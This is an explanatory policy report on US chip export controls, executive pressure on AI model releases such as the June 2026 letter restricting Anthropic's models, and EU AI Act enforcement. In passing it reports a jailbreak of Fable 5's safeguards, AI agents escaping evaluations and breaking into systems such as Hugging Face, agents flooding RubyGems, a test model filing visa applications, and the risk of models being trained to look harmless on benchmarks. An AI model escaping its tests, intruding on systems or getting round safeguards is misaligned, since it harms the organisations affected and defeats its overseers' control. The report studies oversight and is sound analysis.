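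| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restricts remote access by Chinese AI firms | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Tells Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Requires talks with allies on chipmaking tools, then US controls on foreign toolmakers | Cleared, with softer terms on servicing |
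| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce license remote access to controlled chips | Passed the House; not law |

Lawmakers had also circulated language from a fourth chip bill, the BLADE Act, but it was not among the three that Scott cleared.

The OVERWATCH Act, which has since changed considerably, originally required Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, so that Congress could block them by joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would normally have needed two-thirds of both chambers to stop a licence he supported. Congress has never blocked an arms sale through a similar procedure. A statutory ban is much stronger because officials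 cannot approve the sale at all.

Lau and colleagues described a draft with a permanent ban, but a few days later Eastland reported a minimum of 18 months. If the bill became law in December 2026, an 18-month ban would end in mid-2028, while Trump was still in office. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and the H200, which he approved for sale, is below the ban's threshold. On Eastland's account, the act would mostly prevent concessions that Trump says he does not intend to make.

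Trump will probably sign the defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the president wants the bill's military spending and so will have to accept almost anything attached to it. Republican leaders also have a reason to act in December, because Democrats could write stricter terms once they control both chambers in January.

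### Allies that make the equipment

China can also make its own AI chips, and the United States depends on allies to limit this. Since 2019, the Netherlands has barred ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In 2023 it also restricted sales of the best older-generation machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. China can still buy less advanced DUV machines, and SMIC, its largest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make Huawei's AI processors. By one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

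Washington can ask allies for matching controls or impose its own on their companies. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended US control to more foreign-made chipmaking tools. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the market for it.

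The MATCH Act would cover most of the DUV machines still on sale to China and give allies eight months to adopt matching rules before the United States acted alone. The Netherlands and the European Commission oppose the bill. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current version would let the company do so with American permission.

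The dispute is partly about money. China provided 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share at Japan's Tokyo Electron and America's Applied Materials. Those sales help pay for the research that keeps the companies ahead of Chinese competitors. The restrictions would also affect ordinary chips for cars and household electronics, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of one widely used type.

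The November rule also burdens friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify for "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. The United Arab Emirates also faces a new licence requirement, though preapproved companies are exempt. Under the rule, Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia has meanwhile announced that data centres must disclose their chip imports and power use.

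### China's own controls

China has similar leverage over minerals. It dominates the refining of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which manufacturers need for some chips, magnets and military equipment. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for seven rare earths in April 2025. In October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, it announced controls on foreign-made goods that contain even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. These controls worked much like the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended the October controls for a year as part of the truce in which Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule.

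China could restrict AI software as well. In 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. It could require the same kind of licence for model weights. That could stop future releases, but it would have little effect on models that Chinese developers have already published, because anyone can copy them.

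### How much the controls have limited China

No single figure measures the controls' effect on China's computing power, because researchers would have to estimate how many chips China would have bought without them. The licensing records give a rough idea of demand, with sellers seeking permission for 3.4 million chips in about five months, though some may have asked for more than they expected to get. According to HeadTopics, BIS also refused ByteDance and Alibaba more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese companies wanted far more American computing power than they could get legally.

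Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted in testimony on 1 December 2026 that some of its chips had reached China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to a customer it expected to divert them (*The Business Times' Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*). By May 2026, BIS had licensed more than six times as many chips as the median estimate for smuggling in all of 2024. If companies had delivered them all, the H200 decision would have added more to China's computing power than smuggling did.

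The equipment controls have made Chinese chips expensive to produce. Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times think only about 40 percent of the advanced chips SMIC makes with DUV machines are usable, compared with the usual 80 percent. An analyst at the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. But Chinese suppliers' share of the country's market for chipmaking tools has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The controls have probably slowed China for now and given it a stronger reason to build an industry that they can't affect.

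### Safety or rivalry

The safety case for chip controls is that they limit how many developers can train dangerous models and give governments time to prepare. The controls could do this even if officials adopt them for military reasons. The case against them is that they make cooperation harder and push the United States and China to race. Huang argues that they also give Huawei a protected home market. If he is right, the United States will eventually lose the leverage it would need to demand safety measures from Chinese developers.

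So far the United States has barely used that leverage for safety. None of the listed conditions on H200 sales required a buyer to test its models, publish a safety framework or report incidents. BIS checked who would get the chips and collected money for the Treasury, but it did not restrict what models a licensed company could train.

Location tracking could be more useful for safety than the sales bans, because an international limit on frontier training would require governments to know where large numbers of chips are. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use software that lets American officials audit where Nvidia's processors are. China would probably not accept an agreement based on that software unless it could also check the chips in American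 data centres.

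## How the US executive restrains model releases without a licensing law

No American statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026 the executive branch persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model, and a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide. The state frontier laws give no official the power to impose such restrictions. The administration relied on voluntary agreements, informal requests and, in Anthropic's case, export-control law.

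| Instrument | Date | What the government wants | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | August 2024 and May 2026 | Access to models before and after release | No legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Up to 30 days' early access to models with strong hacking abilities | No penalty under the order |
| Request to OpenAI | June 2026 | A first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners only | No stated penalty |
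| Is-informed letter to Anthropic | 12 June 2026, withdrawn 30 June | A licence before any foreign person gets Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Civil fines, and prison for wilful violations |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No penalty under the Accord |

### Testing agreements and the June order

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, works through voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. CAISI may test their models before and after release, and the companies may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to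 Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions let testers measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. CAISI can report a danger to the developer but cannot force the developer to delay a release.

President Trump added another voluntary procedure on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had invited leading AI executives to the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

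Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the procedure. Officials develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. Because the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

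Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. S&P Global (2026) instead describes it as a period before public release.

Section 3(c) of the order states that Section 3 does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials may do under that section. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so the order did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic ten days later.

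In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order "voluntary in form" but thinks it creates a significant system for reviewing models before release. The White House also pressed companies to take part. According to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026), it publicly urged Meta in late June to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing.

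Officials had 60 days to design the framework, and the White House announced on 3 August that it was final. The announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date for testing. It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking benchmark would help developers train models to look harmless on it. But the administration could keep the test questions classified and still publish the procedure, so that outsiders could check whether officials treat every developer alike.

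### OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had previewed the model's capabilities to officials, and on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step". OpenAI expected a broader release within weeks and hoped to agree on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted the case for extensive testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

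No published rule supported the request, so OpenAI could in theory have refused. But by then Anthropic had lost the use of its own best models for two weeks, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid a similar order. At the start of July, the government was still negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*).

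### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used such letters to block chip sales, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had just released. The requirement applied to every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

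In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, but that would have cut off an American working in Paris and still given access to a Canadian student in Chicago. To comply exactly, the company needed to know every user's nationality and immigration status. It said it could not get this information at short notice, and within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

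Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a company trusted by both had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. News reports identified the company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak could have helped someone mount a serious cyberattack, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to repair the model or withdraw it.

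Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software weaknesses. It said the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the test results.

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemptions did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

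In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, and to report malicious activity to the government. It also agreed to work with officials on protocols, standards and releases for "future models", whereas the original letter applied only to two models. Officials can refer to this commitment whenever Anthropic prepares a new release, even though the licence requirement has gone.

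Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their approval. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied. He said the government had assessed the model's risks and that this kind of assessment was CAISI's job.

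His answer gives developers a reason to be wary of CAISI's testing agreements, because a company that voluntarily gives CAISI a model without its safeguards may be supplying the evidence for an order against it. That could discourage cooperation, but a company that refuses may also worry officials. The procedure in the June order is also hard to describe as wholly voluntary. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that procedure.

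### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of serving military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

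Neither provision fits the letter well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, whereas the letter applied to people of every foreign nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground "without precedent". Section 4817(b) applies to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. A challenger could ask when that process had identified Anthropic's models, even if Kessler is right that most is-informed letters need no interagency review.

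The larger dispute is about what a customer receives. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the servers that run it. For foreign persons in the United States, the government relies on the deemed-export rule, which treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to their home country. For customers abroad, the government has to show that running a model remotely amounts to sending the model to their country.

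Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". Weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who work with them, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw. He suggests that, to cover customers, the government could argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology too, because they contain information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks.

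Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects that argument as applied to this letter. Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models, not on particular answers, and did not name any controlled item that the answers would help to make. BIS had also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and an answer that a model has not yet written offers only potential access.

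The government's earlier positions support the sceptics too. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website in June. The House voted for the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that its members also thought BIS lacked authority over remote access.

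Commerce could reply that access to a model may let a competitor copy its abilities through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting capabilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. With enough work, a programmer can reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code.

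Comparing distillation to reverse engineering a large program may understate the danger, because distillation could be more practical. But the export rule depends on whether the company released its technology, not on how easily others can copy it. If distillation makes remote access as risky as handing over the weights, Congress has a good reason to change the definition of an export, as the Remote Access Security Act would.

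Anthropic might also have used an exception for software already widely available to the public, which the essay calls a plausible defence. But Anthropic's best argument is that customers never receive the model, which makes it hard to claim that the company has already distributed it to the public.

Rozenshtein and the essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that giving a foreign person the weights can be an export, and Rozenshtein also considers it "far from clear" that remote use counts as an export. The letter's legal basis was therefore strongest for a few Anthropic employees and weakest for the millions of ordinary users who felt most of its effect.

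### The lawsuit of 23 June

Anthropic negotiated with the government, but one of its customers sued. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the letter and block its enforcement. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory authority and that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from economic sanctions. The second argument is weaker because the protection comes from the sanctions statute, and the export statute has no equivalent.

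Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which left the court little to block. Judges usually dismiss a case as moot when the government withdraws the disputed order, unless the government may well issue a similar one. Kessler's remark about the tools at his disposal would help a plaintiff argue that it might. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

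A future challenger would also be unable to use the usual grounds for suing a federal agency. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a judge strike down an agency decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from that kind of review. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but this is much harder to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court accepted that such a claim was possible but refused to suspend a Chinese company's place on the Entity List.

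### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the summer's incidents with AI agents, the White House turned to collective promises. On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign the accord.

Under the AI Responsibility Accord, the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use for dangerous capabilities and attempts to access computer systems without permission. An internal team would check those controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the work. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these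 steps into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

A company that breaks the Accord could still face legal action, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, as it has done for years with privacy policies. A developer that advertised its compliance but never hired an auditor would run that risk. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

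The outside audits may also prove less than they seem to. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it was "very difficult" to generalize from a test to other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Evaluators also lack uniform rules, have less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest.

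On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, federal personnel chief Scott Kupor, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is investigating several AI companies. Trump said the leaders would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

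The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and did not discuss new laws or rules. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and Michael is to build a system for reporting them. No statute appears to require companies to use that system, although California law already requires reports of this kind.

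The Force's first concrete result came on 3 December, when its members and the six companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls into practice. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet. These dates make the Accord easier to check, but none is a deadline for an auditor to finish or publish a report.

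The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will be the department's main contact with the Force and will coordinate the department's AI prosecutions and civil suits. It will also absorb the work of the task force that Attorney General Bondi created in January to challenge state AI laws in court.

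### Speed without a published standard

The argument for the June letter is that it was fast. If Sacks described the flaw correctly, thousands of people could have found it before BIS finished an ordinary rulemaking, and Congress would have taken even longer. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to stop dangerous releases. A few days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to "block or deter deployment" when outside assessments found unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the letter offered very little protection against either.

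No public standard determined which models needed a licence, so a developer could not tell from the Fable 5 case whether its next model would need one. BIS can instead publish a temporary control on a newly identified technology, using a holding category called 0Y521. Mayer Brown suggests that officials could use this category to set technical parameters for all developers. This would be slower the first time, but companies would know the limit from then on.

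It is harder to judge whether the government treated companies equally. It reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and it sent Anthropic an order but OpenAI only a request. One innocent explanation is that OpenAI agreed to limit its model before release, while Anthropic, on the government's account, had refused to withdraw one already in use. But the Pentagon had tried to brand Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. Even a justified order was bound to look vindictive in those circumstances, and the Commerce Department had no published test or reasoned decision to point to in response.

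An independent testing office would help, but CAISI has become less independent. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told officials to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers will find it harder to trust an assessment if the assessors answer to the people who decide whom to restrict.

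Members of both parties objected to how BIS works. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

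Until Congress passes a suspension power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, the executive can act quickly only by stretching a law written for another purpose or by asking companies to cooperate. This also weakens the states' position, because a developer can comply with every duty in California's SB 53 and still have to withdraw its model over a federal letter that California had no part in and may not be able to read.

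Foreign customers had even less say. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes growing concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June. The exemption covered their foreign employees, but a hospital or power company in an allied country had to wait until the government fully withdrew the restrictions. Unlike the Biden administration's chip rule, Lutnick's letter did not treat allies more favourably than other countries.

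Foreign governments are also "foreign persons" under the export regulations, so under the letter's terms even Britain's AI Security Institute would have needed an American licence to use or test the two models. Allied governments could complain to Washington, but they had no formal right to advance notice or a hearing. To avoid this problem, a government can pay for a second supplier, or run a model with published weights on its own computers, where it would keep access even if an American company received such a letter. Some of the strongest such models are Chinese, so frequent use of this power could push allies towards the developers that US export controls are meant to hold back.

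## How EU rules reach developers abroad and how other governments push back

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers with no office in Europe. A company can do this by selling access over the internet or by publishing weights that Europeans can download. If a company in San Francisco trains a model in Texas and sells access to a hospital in Munich, the model falls under EU law even though its weights never leave Texas. When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to treat a foreigner's use of a model as an export, a step the European Commission doesn't need to take to regulate a model that Europeans can buy.

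Article 54 of the Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside the EU before it first sells a model there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

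Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act adds further duties for models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to belong in this category despite the computation used to train it, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

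Article 55 then requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

These duties also apply to open-source models, though Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that such models can be exempt from some documentation rules if they do not pose systemic risk. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

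California's SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to follow the framework it wrote for itself. Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets an external standard, so the European Commission can find that a developer did too little even if it followed its own plan.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify which tests are enough or how secure a data centre must be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which concerns only models with systemic risk, asks developers to write a safety framework, as many had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. They must also report to the AI Office on each model and, with some exceptions, let independent outsiders test it.

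Signing the Code is voluntary. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that they can count on "increased trust". A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The safety chapter therefore seems to have been easier for American companies to accept than the copyright one. No leading Chinese developer was on the list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025.

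### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it had already held with developers for a year before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as "a first tool of choice". If they fail, the Commission can move to formal steps:

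| Provision | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Article 91 | Require documents and other information |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model itself or through independent experts |
| Article 93 | Require compliance or risk mitigation, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Article 101 | Fine the provider |

Refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*). An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers practical details, such as how a company must give evaluators access and how it can respond to preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The Commission can also learn of problems from companies that build on a model, which may complain if they think its provider has broken the rules (European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream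 providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026), and from whistleblowers, who can report confidentially to the AI Office.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, so it would take 600 violations to reach the same amount.

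When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Losing the European market could cost a developer more than the fine. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales, a fifth of them in Europe, would lose $4 billion a year if it withdrew all its models there.

These powers need technical staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Days later the Commission announced another 38 staff for the AI Office, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose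 models by 2030.

Until August the Commission also depended on developers' goodwill. By May it had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to the Mythos model, which Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* also reports that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. Britain got further than the EU without a frontier AI statute, probably because the institute had years of experience with such tests. The Commission is now building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

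### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. One set went to developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked them how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access outside evaluators get, whether the developers act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

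The other set concerned copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the recipients were more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor joined the informal talks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave different numbers in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She put about 10 companies in the safety group and about 20 in the copyright group, and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among them.

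OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced closer questioning because both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests during the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the scientific panel that advises it on general-purpose models, to discuss loss of control.

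On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give her office an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told reporters that her office had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

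The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had found no breaches and issued no fines under these rules.

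### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The planned cases may depend on a legal point that also limits the EU's reach abroad. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think the Act did not apply to agents that escaped during evaluations, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

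The official's position is sensible policy, but no provision states it in those words. Article 55 gives the Commission better support because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may rely on this article and treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment. The Act's preamble also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, although a preamble can only help a court interpret the articles.

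The Commission has a further argument available in OpenAI's case. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the whole incident within the reporting duty, including the internal model's part.

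The Commission's case would be much weaker if only unreleased models had been involved. A developer that sells nothing in Europe, or uses its most dangerous model only for its own research, could harm Europeans without clearly coming under the Act.

Another weakness of the reporting duty is that the Act defines a serious incident in terms written for finished AI systems, and "serious harm to property" may mean only physical damage. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages.

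### The Brussels effect

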